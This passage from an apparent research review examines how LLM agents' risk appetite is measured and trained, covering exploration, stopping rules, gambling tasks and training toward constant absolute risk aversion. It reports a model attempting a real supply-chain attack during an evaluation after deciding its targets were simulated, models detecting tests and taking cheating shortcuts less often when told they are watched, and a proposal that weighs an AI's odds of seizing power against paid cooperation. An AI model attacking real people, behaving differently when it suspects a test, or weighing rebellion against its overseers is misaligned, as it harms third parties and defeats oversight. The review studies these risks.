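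Newer results are more mixed. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the options either helpful or misleading names. The table shows results by turn 9 of a three-option game about clothing. Regret measures missed reward, so lower is better.

| Model | Options tried, helpful names | Regret | Options tried, misleading names | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
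| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 0.22 |

OLMo tried a single option whether the names were helpful or misleading, so the same behaviour looks efficient in the first case and reckless in the second. Its mistake was relying too heavily on the names, which has little to do with impatience. Gemini tried nearly every option and did slightly worse as a result when the names were helpful.

Exploration has also increased in some newer reasoning models. In a purchasing task from *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues counted how often a model proposed a plan it had not tried before. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so more often than o4-mini on the medium and hard versions, and o4-mini did so more often than o3-mini. But exploring more was not clearly linked to higher scores.

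Poor information-gathering can also take the opposite form. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used four buttons, one that showed red 90% of the time and three that each showed red 50% of the time. The player had a fixed number of presses to find the biased button, and only the final answer counted. The best strategy was to keep pressing the button most likely to be the biased one.

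All the models were worse than people at gathering evidence, though in one set-up the difference was not statistically clear. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost at random, so it spread its presses too widely rather than settling too early. Extended reasoning mainly helped models interpret the evidence. It cut losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points on average, but losses from poor button presses by only 3.0. Because the number of presses was fixed, the experiment does not show whether the models would have stopped too soon.

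### Stopping too early and too late

An agent that can decide when to stop may act on incomplete facts. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites that revealed part of the price late. In 35 of 60 runs, GPT-5.6 Terra, at a low reasoning setting, bought the product with the late charges when a better purchase was available. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

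Other agents wait too long to answer. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes agents that keep looking for confirmation after they have enough facts to answer, until they run out of turns. Its remedy is to prompt an agent to commit to an answer once it has used 70% of its turns and confirmed at least two facts.

Changing the prompt can move a model from persisting too long towards stopping too early. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents often kept querying a source after judging its results useless. When the prompt said they could answer without evidence, Qwen3-8B stopped sooner, but not at better moments. On questions where the source began working after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. When the prompt stated a step limit instead, agents tended to stop at that limit. A poor rule for deciding when to stop would explain these results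 better than a stable impulsive trait would.

### Is "impulsive" a useful description?

For most of these results, "explores too little" and "stops too early" are better descriptions than "impulsive". A developer can measure these problems by counting the options the agent tried or the facts it was still missing when it acted. The two problems may also need different fixes, such as making the agent try every option once or check the final price before it buys.

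In theory, impatience could be a broader trait that produces both a preference for money now and a failure to explore, because an agent that values future rewards less has less reason to explore. Suppose trying a new option costs 10 cents now and should earn an extra cent in every later round. If the agent values each round at 95% of the one before, the future gains are worth 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 cents, so it should try the option. At 85%, they are worth less than 6 cents, so it should not.

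But none of these studies checked whether the models that prefer money now also explore less or stop sooner. *EconEvals* includes both a patience test and a measure of exploration, but only four models have published results on both, which is too few to establish a link. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that impulsiveness is a single trait. It analysed agents' written steps and found separate factors for how much an agent analyses what it has just seen and how often it states a plan.

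It would be fair to call an agent impulsive if it stopped early even when waiting carried no penalty and it knew that waiting would help. To test for this, researchers would have to vary the penalty for each extra step and ask the agent what it expects to gain from taking one. Unlike a patient agent, which would stop sooner as the penalty rose, an impulsive one would stop early whatever the penalty.

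## Do the scores measure risk appetite or something else?

A score from a balloon, card or betting task usually reflects other things besides risk appetite, such as skill with probabilities or a model's guess about the purpose of the test. Researchers can separate many of these influences, but few studies have tried more than one or two of the necessary checks. Some models rank in the same order of boldness across several tasks, though there are important exceptions.

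### Two agents that both aim for 80 pumps

Suppose two agents play the usual balloon task. Burst points run from 1 to 128, and a risk-neutral player who knows the range aims for 64 pumps. Both agents aim for 80 on every balloon, so they get the same score.

The bold agent uses the correct range but gives extra weight to large wins, valuing a win of k pumps at k^a, with a above 1. Its chance of reaching k pumps is (128 − k)/128, so it picks the k that maximises k^a × (128 − k), which is 128a/(a + 1). If a is 5/3, it picks 80 pumps.

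The mistaken agent is risk-neutral but thinks burst points run from 1 to 160, so it aims for half of 160, which is also 80.

| | Bold agent | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|
| Burst range it believes in | 1 to 128 | 1 to 160 |
| Chance it sees of banking 80 pumps | 37.5% | 50% |
| Average gain it expects per balloon | 30 pumps | 40 pumps |
| Average gain it really gets | 30 pumps | 30 pumps |
| Target after learning the true range | 80 pumps | 64 pumps |

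A researcher can tell the agents apart by telling them the true range, because only the mistaken agent will change its target. Letting them keep playing is much less effective. Over 30 balloons, the mistaken agent expects 15 bursts and will typically see about 19. But even if its belief were correct, it would see 19 or more about one time in ten, so a sensible learner could finish the task without noticing the error.

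The difference matters to a developer. Better information would fix the mistaken agent's behaviour and do nothing to the bold one's.

### Skill at working out the odds

A model that always maximizes expected value can look cautious in one task and reckless in another. In the Iowa task it settles on the decks whose payoffs vary less, and in the Cambridge task it stakes 95% of its points. The models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like this in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*.

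To distinguish risk appetite from calculation, a researcher could make the riskier option better on average in half the rounds and worse in the other half. A model that only compares averages would switch between the options, while a strongly risk-seeking one would keep choosing the riskier option. The most informative rounds are those where both options have the same average, such as a sure 10 points against a coin flip for 20 or nothing. Comparing averages gives no reason to prefer either option in these rounds, so a consistent preference is better evidence of risk appetite, provided that the researcher also varies which option comes first.

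Skill doesn't explain everything. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models usually stated the expected value correctly but often chose against it. Following expected value can also be seen as an attitude to risk, namely risk neutrality, but the reason for a choice affects what the agent will do when the odds or the instructions change.

### Memory of a famous task

A model's training data may identify decks C and D as the good ones in the Iowa task, or 64 pumps as the best target in the balloon task. GPT-4o's choices stayed similar when Li and colleagues reworded their tasks, which suggests that the choices were not simply a response to a familiar description.

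Rewording the task may not be enough, though. Four options with regular gains and occasional heavy penalties are easy to recognise even if the decks are renamed treasure chests. A better test changes the task's parameters so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, if balloons burst somewhere between 1 and 32 pumps, the best target is 16, and a player who aims for 64 from memory will burst every balloon.

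A model has no feedback when it picks its first card in the Iowa task. If it picks from deck C or D far more than half the time over many runs, and still does when the decks are reordered, it has probably seen the task before.

Recall of training data is harder to rule out in poker. Training data includes a great deal of poker strategy, so a difference in how boldly two models play could reflect the advice they learned rather than how they treat risk elsewhere.

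### Wording and option order

Mikaelson and colleagues found that even for a leading model, Claude Opus 5, the layout of a simple gamble can matter more than the differences between models.

To check how much the scores depend on the prompt, researchers can run each task with several wordings, labels and orders, then compare the spread of one model's scores with the gaps between models. If the spread is larger, a ranking from any single prompt is unreliable.

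Some changes in wording should affect the result. A sensible agent may accept a gamble with points in a game and refuse the same gamble with a teacher's pension. A different result is evidence against the test only if the new wording leaves the situation the same, as a new label or a synonym does.

### No real stakes

Many of these tasks have prompts stating that nothing is at stake. The poker prompt in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* described the game as closed research and "not a real-money decision" so that models would not refuse to gamble. This wording may also have led the models to take more risks than they would with someone's savings.

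One could test this by giving the points a use. For example, the agent's final balance could set how many searches it may run in a second scored task. If the agent plays more carefully under this rule, the ordinary version of the task overstates its appetite for risk. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most models became more cautious when a prompt attached consequences to the tokens, though those consequences existed only in the prompt.

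A model can believe that nothing is real when the stakes are real, so that belief alone is not a reason to dismiss risky play. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation.

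In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same caution applies to dismissing a bad bet in a balloon game as "only a game", although such a bet is far less serious than a cyberattack.

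### Too few runs

The poker study shows how many decisions a stable score can require. Its basic unit is a block of 100 hands. If a model enters 20% of hands on average, its entry rate will vary by about 4 percentage points from block to block by chance alone. An average over 30 blocks has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and an average over 10 blocks about 1.3 points.

The researchers used 30 blocks for most comparisons but only 10 for each size of the model's own chip stack. Two averages of 10 blocks each must differ by roughly 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so smaller differences between stack sizes may be noise.

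Running a model 30 times on the same prompt adds little information if it gives the same answer each time. It is better to vary the sequence of wins and losses between runs, and to give every model the same set of sequences so that none looks bold just because it had a lucky start.

### Fitted parameters that the data cannot pin down

Researchers often turn choices into numbers for traits such as loss aversion, but very different numbers can describe the same choices. Suppose an agent accepts a coin flip to win or lose $10 in 27% of trials. A common equation for the chance of accepting is:

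P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(0.5 × gain − 0.5 × λ × loss)))

Here λ is loss aversion and β is consistency. At least two explanations fit the 27% equally well.

| Explanation | λ | β | Accepts win $10 / lose $10 | Accepts win $20 / lose $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly loss-averse but erratic | 2 | 0.2 | 27% | 50% |
| Mildly loss-averse and consistent | 1.2 | 1 | 27% | 98% |

A researcher who offered only the $10 gamble could not choose between these explanations. The $20 gamble separates them easily.

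This problem is worse with very consistent models. If an agent accepts the $20 gamble every time, the researcher learns little more than that the agent's λ is probably below 2. The useful gambles are those the agent accepts only some of the time, and a very consistent model has few of them.

Li and colleagues checked that their fitting procedure settled on stable values, but this does not show that the values describe the player correctly. Their Cambridge results include a strong bias towards red boxes for Gemini 1.5 Pro and a similarly strong bias against red for DeepSeek-R1. Yet both models almost always bet on the more common colour, whichever it was. Since the biases hardly ever changed the choice of colour, they may be a product of the equations.

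Parameter recovery is a standard safeguard. The researcher simulates players with known values of λ and β, has them play the same rounds as the model, and fits the equations to their choices. If the fit doesn't return the known values, its estimates for the model can't be trusted. Those estimates might still summarise differences between players, but they shouldn't carry labels such as "loss-averse".

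### When the model knows it is a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, from another developer, scored 60% on a measure of test awareness by the Singapore lab Neo Research.

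Given the 96% figure, researchers should assume that a capable model recognises a gambling task as a test. A balloon game would be hard to disguise, and the poker task was explicitly labelled a benchmark in its prompt. Scores from such tasks describe what a model does when it has good reason to think it is playing a game.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it, or believe it without acting on it, so AISI's figure does not mean that 96% of the model's behaviour was an act. The figure also comes from alignment tests, where a model can often guess which behaviour its examiners want. In a balloon task, it might equally well guess that they want high earnings, caution or humanlike play.

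In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema uses "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Someone interpreting a risk score needs to know both the size and the direction of that change.

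Two experiments tried to measure such a change, and their results differ. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect statements of the objective moved performance in opposite directions.

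peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment.

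These findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment mentions a test and hints that it is about behaviour rather than results, so Fable 5.2 could have been responding to the hint. The models also differ, and a newer model may be better at using such hints.

The same method would work for gambling tasks. A researcher could tell some copies of a model that the balloon task measures earnings, tell others that it measures caution, and tell the rest nothing about its purpose. If the number of pumps changes with the stated purpose, then the ordinary score partly reflects what the model assumes the researcher wants.

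An agent that recognizes a test may behave worse in it than in real use. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gaps were largest for models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that treats a betting task as a game to win could likewise look more reckless than it is at work.

### Consistent boldness in three tasks

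The best evidence that a model has a single risk appetite comes from the July 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, which gave drone, triage and investment tasks to six models and 100 people. Recording each danger rating separately from the decision helps distinguish an agent that knowingly takes a risk from one that misjudges the danger.

Each model completed 100 trials of each task. The researchers fitted a curve that gives the expected decision, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), at each danger rating from 0 to 100. A model's boldness is the average height of its curve. Its sensitivity is how steeply the curve falls as the rating rises.

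Without Grok 4, the other five models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. If the orders were random, the chance of this would be one in 14,400. The researchers excluded Grok 4 after seeing the results, but even if they could have dropped any one of the six models, the chance would be at most one in 2,400, so luck is a poor explanation.

With Grok included, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the other two falls to 0.33, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with six models. Grok's decisions were also the least consistent. When it gave similar danger ratings in the triage task, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

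The stable order could also come from differences in how the models rate danger. Suppose two models act identically in every situation, but one always rates the danger 20 points higher. At any given rating, that model is in a safer situation than the other, so it will appear bolder. A habit of giving high ratings could carry over across decisions about drones, patients and investments, and produce a consistent order even if the models have the same risk appetite. Asking the models to rate situations with known odds would reveal such a habit.

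In the drone task, the model rated the danger only after the flight, when it had seen a summary of its collisions and remaining battery. A model that flew aggressively and hit several walls might then rate the environment as dangerous, which would make it look as if it had knowingly taken a large risk. In the triage and investment tasks, the model gave its rating when it made the decision.

The measure of caution in the drone task is also questionable. The researchers counted upward and downward moves as corrections for wind, but the wind pushes the drone horizontally. These moves cannot undo that push, but they can take the drone around a wall, so the score may partly measure how a model deals with obstacles.

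Sensitivity to danger did not carry over between tasks, which limits what the boldness score can predict. A model that always makes a level 3 decision has an average of 3. So does a model that moves steadily from level 5 when it detects no danger to level 1 when it detects extreme danger, but only the second model acts more cautiously as danger increases.

### How models adjust at the poker table

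*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also from July 2026, tests whether models adjust when the risk changes. It used six models in no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. The researchers counted how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the first shared cards were dealt.

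When all six players at a table were copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 played the most boldly. It entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered only 18% to 23%.

The researchers then increased the risk in two ways. They raised the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, which raised the stakes for every player. Separately, they cut one model's stack from 1,000 chips to 500 or 100 and left its opponents' stacks unchanged. The middle columns of the table show the average change, in percentage points, for each increase in the blinds.

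| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised | Response to a smaller stack of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 | Entered and raised less |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 | Largest fall in hands entered |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 | Entered and raised less |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 | Kept entering, but raised less with 100 chips |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 | Entered slightly less |
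| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 | Almost no change |

The models differed a good deal, but each responded to the two pressures in a similar way. No model started gambling desperately when short of chips, which is some evidence against a general tendency to gamble more when behind. However, the researchers gave the model its small stack at the start, so it had not lost chips to get there.

The researchers suggest that Gemini's play may have stayed steady because it was already careful enough for any level of risk, or because it ignored information that should have changed its play. The frequency of its bets isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. One would need to check whether its decisions in particular hands were good at each stack size.

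The other models' scores may also depend on skill. Good players with only five or ten big blinds left mostly fold or go all in, so a model that raises less may be playing short stacks badly rather than prudently.

The opponents also affected the scores. When six different models shared a table, GPT-5.4 entered and raised more often than it had among copies of itself, and Gemini did so less often. The researchers compare this to social polarisation, but a simpler explanation is that both models followed fixed rules throughout and faced different bets. Among cautious opponents, GPT-5.4 will less often face a raise before its turn, so entering a hand will take fewer chips. Gemini will face more raises than it did among copies of itself.

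### Where the agreement breaks down

Other results are harder to reconcile with a single risk appetite. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had the highest fitted loss aversion of the five models in the Iowa task but made the largest bets in the Cambridge task. GPT-4o had the lowest fitted loss aversion but usually staked less than half its points. Kocielnik and colleagues found that steering directions built from a small model's choices in one task kept an average of only 7% of their effect in another task.

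Models could still have a general appetite for risk despite both results. Loss aversion and bet size are different measures, and following expected value could explain the large bets. People's scores on different gambling tasks also correlate only weakly, although their questionnaire answers suggest a general trait.

The tasks whose scores agree may simply be more alike. Sun and colleagues asked for a danger rating in every task and converted every decision to the same five-point scale, whereas the Iowa and Cambridge tasks have much less in common. A developer could therefore reasonably expect a model that is bold in one test to be bold in a very similar one, but not much more than that. Even among similar tasks, one model in six went from the boldest to the most cautious, and a developer would have had no obvious way to predict which one.

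### Checks for a sound test

The pass marks of 0.8 and 0.5 below are the conventional thresholds given earlier for reliability and convergent validity.

| Check | The test passes if |
|---|---|
| Ask for the agent's estimate of the odds before it chooses | Agents with the same estimate still differ in how much risk they take |
| Include options with equal averages but different spreads | The agent shows a steady preference |
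| Use payoffs that make the textbook answer wrong | The agent learns the new answer |
| Change labels, order and synonyms | Scores from the different versions correlate at 0.8 or more |
| Vary the stated purpose and the consequences | Models keep roughly the same order |
| Repeat with new sequences of wins and losses | Scores from separate sets of runs correlate at 0.8 or more |
| Fit the equations to simulated players | The fit returns the values used in the simulation |
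| Add a task with a different structure | Scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.5 or more |
| Compare scores with behaviour at work | Bolder scores go with riskier decisions |

Simulated players are unnecessary if a test has no fitted equations. For a developer, the most important check is comparing scores with behaviour at work, because a score that predicts risky decisions is useful even if nobody fully understands why it predicts them.

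Sun and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Mikaelson and colleagues, and the poker researchers did not make that comparison. Hsu and Arnesen came closest by matching evaluations with real decisions of a similar kind. They studied safety rather than gambling, so their results show that such a comparison is possible, but not that a balloon or card score would predict anything.

A study of this kind would need to test more models than most existing studies do. A correlation between test scores and behaviour at work would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant with six models, but 0.5 would be enough with 16.

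## Can an agent's risk appetite be set?

Developers can change how much risk a language model accepts, but they cannot yet set it precisely. Instructions are the easiest method, and in one game they changed a model's behaviour over dozens of rounds. Training can also change a model's choices, although researchers have tested the results mainly on single decisions.

### Instructions and personas

Instructions easily change a model's self-reported risk tolerance. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question risk-tolerance questionnaire from financial planning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when the prompt encouraged risk and 15.9 when it encouraged caution. The scores of all six models moved in the instructed direction.

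The earlier steering experiments with cards and balloons showed that a model's questionnaire score can change while its choices stay the same. Slot machines provide a better test. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, the independent researcher Sankalp Dubedy gave GPT-4.1 the role of a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each persona played 150 sessions of up to 50 rounds, and in each round the model either chose a bet or stopped. A win paid double the stake. One machine paid out 50% of the time, one paid out 35% of the time, and one became more likely to pay out after each loss.

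| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average bet, as a share of starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" | 1.1 | 1% |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk" | 7.8 | 5% |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation" | 37.4 | 13% |

The round count includes the decision to stop, so the rich persona made only about 16 bets across all 150 sessions. The poor persona reached the 50-round limit in at least half of its sessions.

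Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 behaved as prospect theory predicts without being told to, because the poor persona took more risk, as people often do when they feel they are behind. But each prompt stated a goal about risk, and a model that followed those goals would produce the same pattern. The starting balances also differed by a factor of 200. Pairing every balance with every goal would show which of them matters.

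The instructions changed how long GPT-4.1 played, but the model learned little from the results. When given the poor persona, it rated the risk near 65 out of 100 throughout a session. Across all personas, it rated the 50% machine's fairness at 60 out of 100 and the 35% machine's at 54. An agent told to take calculated risks may therefore take risks without paying much attention to its results. Goals had a similar effect in the slot-machine study of loss chasing, where asking models to set themselves a target led to more bankruptcies.

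### Induced emotion

An agent can also pick up an emotional tone from its conversation, for example from an angry customer. Ho and colleagues tested whether this affects play in the Iowa task. Before the game, the model wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model chose cards.

In a separate check, six models rated how pleasant and how intense the feeling was, and their ratings clearly separated most of the emotions. Two models confused anger with sadness, so the main experiments used the other four: GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

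On average, emotion had no significant effect on how often the agents chose the good decks, but anger changed how some of them explored. The table shows this effect on agents that received a history of results but kept no notes. The effect size d is the difference between the angry and neutral averages, divided by the standard deviation.

| Model | Effect of anger on decks tried in the first ten rounds (d) |
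|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.85 |
| GPT-oss-20b | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.56 |

Angry Qwen2.5-7B agents also settled on a deck about 11 rounds sooner (d = −1.29), while angry GPT-oss-20b agents settled later (d = +0.85). Anger affected exploration less in agents that wrote a rationale or kept strategy notes, and mostly led them to try fewer decks. Anger made GPT-oss-20b agents with strategy notes less likely to recover from a bad first 20 rounds. It did not significantly change the average score over rounds 21 to 40 for any combination of model and agent design.

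With 18 runs per condition, an effect must reach about d = 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed moderate effects. The Iowa score is also a poor measure of risk appetite. A shift between the two good decks, C and D, would be better evidence that anger changes an agent's risk appetite.

### Training a model's choices

Developers may already be changing models' risk appetite by accident. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest makes them more averse to risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%, and prompts did not remove this caution. This is compatible with the questionnaire results, because a prompt can change a model's score without removing the effect of its training.

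Wang and colleagues also trained models to set their risk appetite. They picked a target utility function, used it to choose between pairs of gambles, and trained models on those choices. Training gave more stable results than prompting, which moved choices in the right direction but not by a controlled amount.

Some models may have no single risk setting to adjust. Before this training, the best-fitting utility function predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices but only 60% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

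### Constant absolute risk aversion

The most ambitious training experiments aim for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), given by the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx). In the earlier example, an α of 0.01 per dollar made a 50% chance of $100 worth about $38. The risk aversion is "constant" because this value doesn't depend on how rich the agent is. Adding existing wealth w multiplies the utility of every outcome by e^(−αw), so the ranking of the options doesn't change.

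The function never rises above zero, so increasing an already large prize adds almost nothing. At this α, a chance p of winning any prize, however large, is worth at most −100 × ln(1 − p) dollars to the agent, or about $69 for a 50% chance and $11 for a 10% chance. The agent would also refuse any coin flip that could lose it $70 or more, whatever the prize.

An investment manager with these preferences would be useless. Under the proposal, agents would apply them only to their own resources, such as money or computing power they can spend as they like.

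### Why modest deals might make agents safer

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make the case for risk-averse agents in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They consider a future AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' and that has some chance of seizing power. If the system is risk-neutral and has a 50% chance of gaining control of the universe's resources, developers would have to offer it more than half of those resources for its cooperation, whereas a risk-averse system would accept far less.

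Suppose a CARA system with α at 0.01 sees a 50% chance that rebellion succeeds and a 51% chance that people keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It gets nothing if the rebellion fails or the promise is broken. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and an unlimited prize is worth 1, rebellion is worth 0.5 and cooperation is worth:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

The two are equal when x is 100 × ln(51), or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the system assigns a 90% probability to being paid, about $81 is enough. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. They recommend paying much more than the minimum, partly to allow for errors in these estimates.

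This argument faces several objections:

- **The system may be confident of winning.** If it thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no payment is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and propose making deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals or help with safety research. But a deal might only delay a rebellion until the system is stronger.
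- **Too much caution also causes problems.** With α at 0.1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01, it would cooperate.
- **Outsiders could bribe it.** Thornley and MacAskill reply that the system would care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, so a huge bribe from someone it distrusts would fail. This reply is weaker against an outsider who pays in advance, since a small bribe might then be enough.
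- **Some work is hard to check.** Paying for good safety research doesn't help if nobody can recognise it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits and delayed payment, which work only if someone can eventually judge the research.
- **It might refuse useful instructions.** A system that puts great weight on avoiding catastrophe could disobey an instruction that slightly raises the chance of one. Thornley and MacAskill concede that payment doesn't fully solve this, and they advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

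The most serious problem is that developers cannot safely train a system on real opportunities to seize power. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution it learns carries over to those opportunities.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

Caution learned from small gambles partly carries over to much larger ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose between "cooperate", the safer option, and "rebel", which offered a smaller chance of a much larger prize.

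| Method | Rate of choosing "cooperate" at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 52% |
| Training on worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | About 70% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

The enormous stakes may also make the test easier than it looks. At an α of 0.01, all prizes above a few hundred dollars have nearly the same utility. A model can therefore often answer correctly by choosing the option less likely to end badly, without having learned the right degree of caution. Detecting this shortcut requires questions where the right answer is to take a favourable gamble.

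### Training on a written character

Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a cautious character instead of showing a model the right answers. Each description contained 8 to 13 statements, including the CARA formula and lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put the description in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. The training questions were 960 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a 20% raise.

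The table shows how often each model chose the "cooperate" option, averaged over three levels of stakes. The last two columns give the best of 12 descriptions and the best of three methods from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Before training | Description in the prompt | Trained on a description | Trained on gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% |
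| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% |

Putting the description in the prompt worked well for all four models, so training is useful mainly because its effect lasts without the prompt. The content of the description also mattered. Describing an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection raised Gemma-4-12B's rate only to 22%, and a risk-seeking description lowered it to 4%.

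Four new tests then changed the format of the decision. The model had to act through a software tool, make a choice inside a larger piece of work, interpret odds given in words, or divide a budget freely. The Qwen models trained on descriptions averaged 90% and 95% across these tests, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on gambles. When dividing the budget without a menu of options, models trained on gambles often put all of it into the risky option. With the Gemma models, however, training on gambles worked at least as well as training on descriptions.

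Surprisingly, the Qwen models did much better in unfamiliar formats than on the main benchmark. The prompts may explain this. The main benchmark's prompts told models to stop reasoning as soon as they could choose and not to explain their calculations, while the descriptions told them to write the calculation out. The new tests did not restrict reasoning or explanations in this way.

### Too much caution and other side effects

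Gemma-4-31B's 91% overstates how well the model learned the target. When Dhoot and colleagues gave it gambles that a CARA agent would only just accept, it was too cautious every time. On a separate test for excessive caution, its share of correct answers fell from 82% before training to 62% afterwards. It seems to have learned to avoid risk in general rather than to apply an α of 0.01.

Some of the caution also carried over to users' money, even though the descriptions included an instruction to follow a user's risk preferences when handling the user's resources. The share of choices about a user's money that matched the CARA target rose from 23% to 57% for Gemma-4-12B, but only from 21% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B.

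All four models became more likely to prefer short-term rewards in multiple-choice questions. Training an agent to be cautious could therefore make it less patient, although nobody has shown that these answers predict how long it would work for a better result. The models' power-seeking answers changed only slightly, and their average scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

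### What training should change over many rounds

These training experiments mostly test single decisions. Even in the software-tool test, the model acted once and did not have to respond to a win or a loss. So the results don't show whether a trained agent would stay cautious after losing several bets in a row.

CARA predicts that an agent will stake the same amount whatever its balance, which researchers could test in a longer game. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even money with a 60% chance of winning. With α at 0.01, its best stake is ln(0.6/0.4) / (2 × 0.01), or about $20, whether it has $100 or $10,000. Under Kelly's rule, it would stake 20% of its balance, which is $20 in the first case and $2,000 in the second.

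An agent that had learned CARA would keep betting about $20 after both wins and losses, as long as it knew the odds and could afford the bet. If its bets grew after losses, the training would have failed to prevent loss chasing, even if the agent gave perfect answers to single gambles.

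## What do the tests say about agents at work?

Balloon, card and betting tasks show which habits to look for in an agent at work, but not how much risk it will take there. In the most detailed record of trading agents, users' settings and the trading software affected risk more than the model's reasoning did. Developers therefore have better reason to rely on firm limits than on a risk-appetite score.

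### Where risk appears in an agent's work

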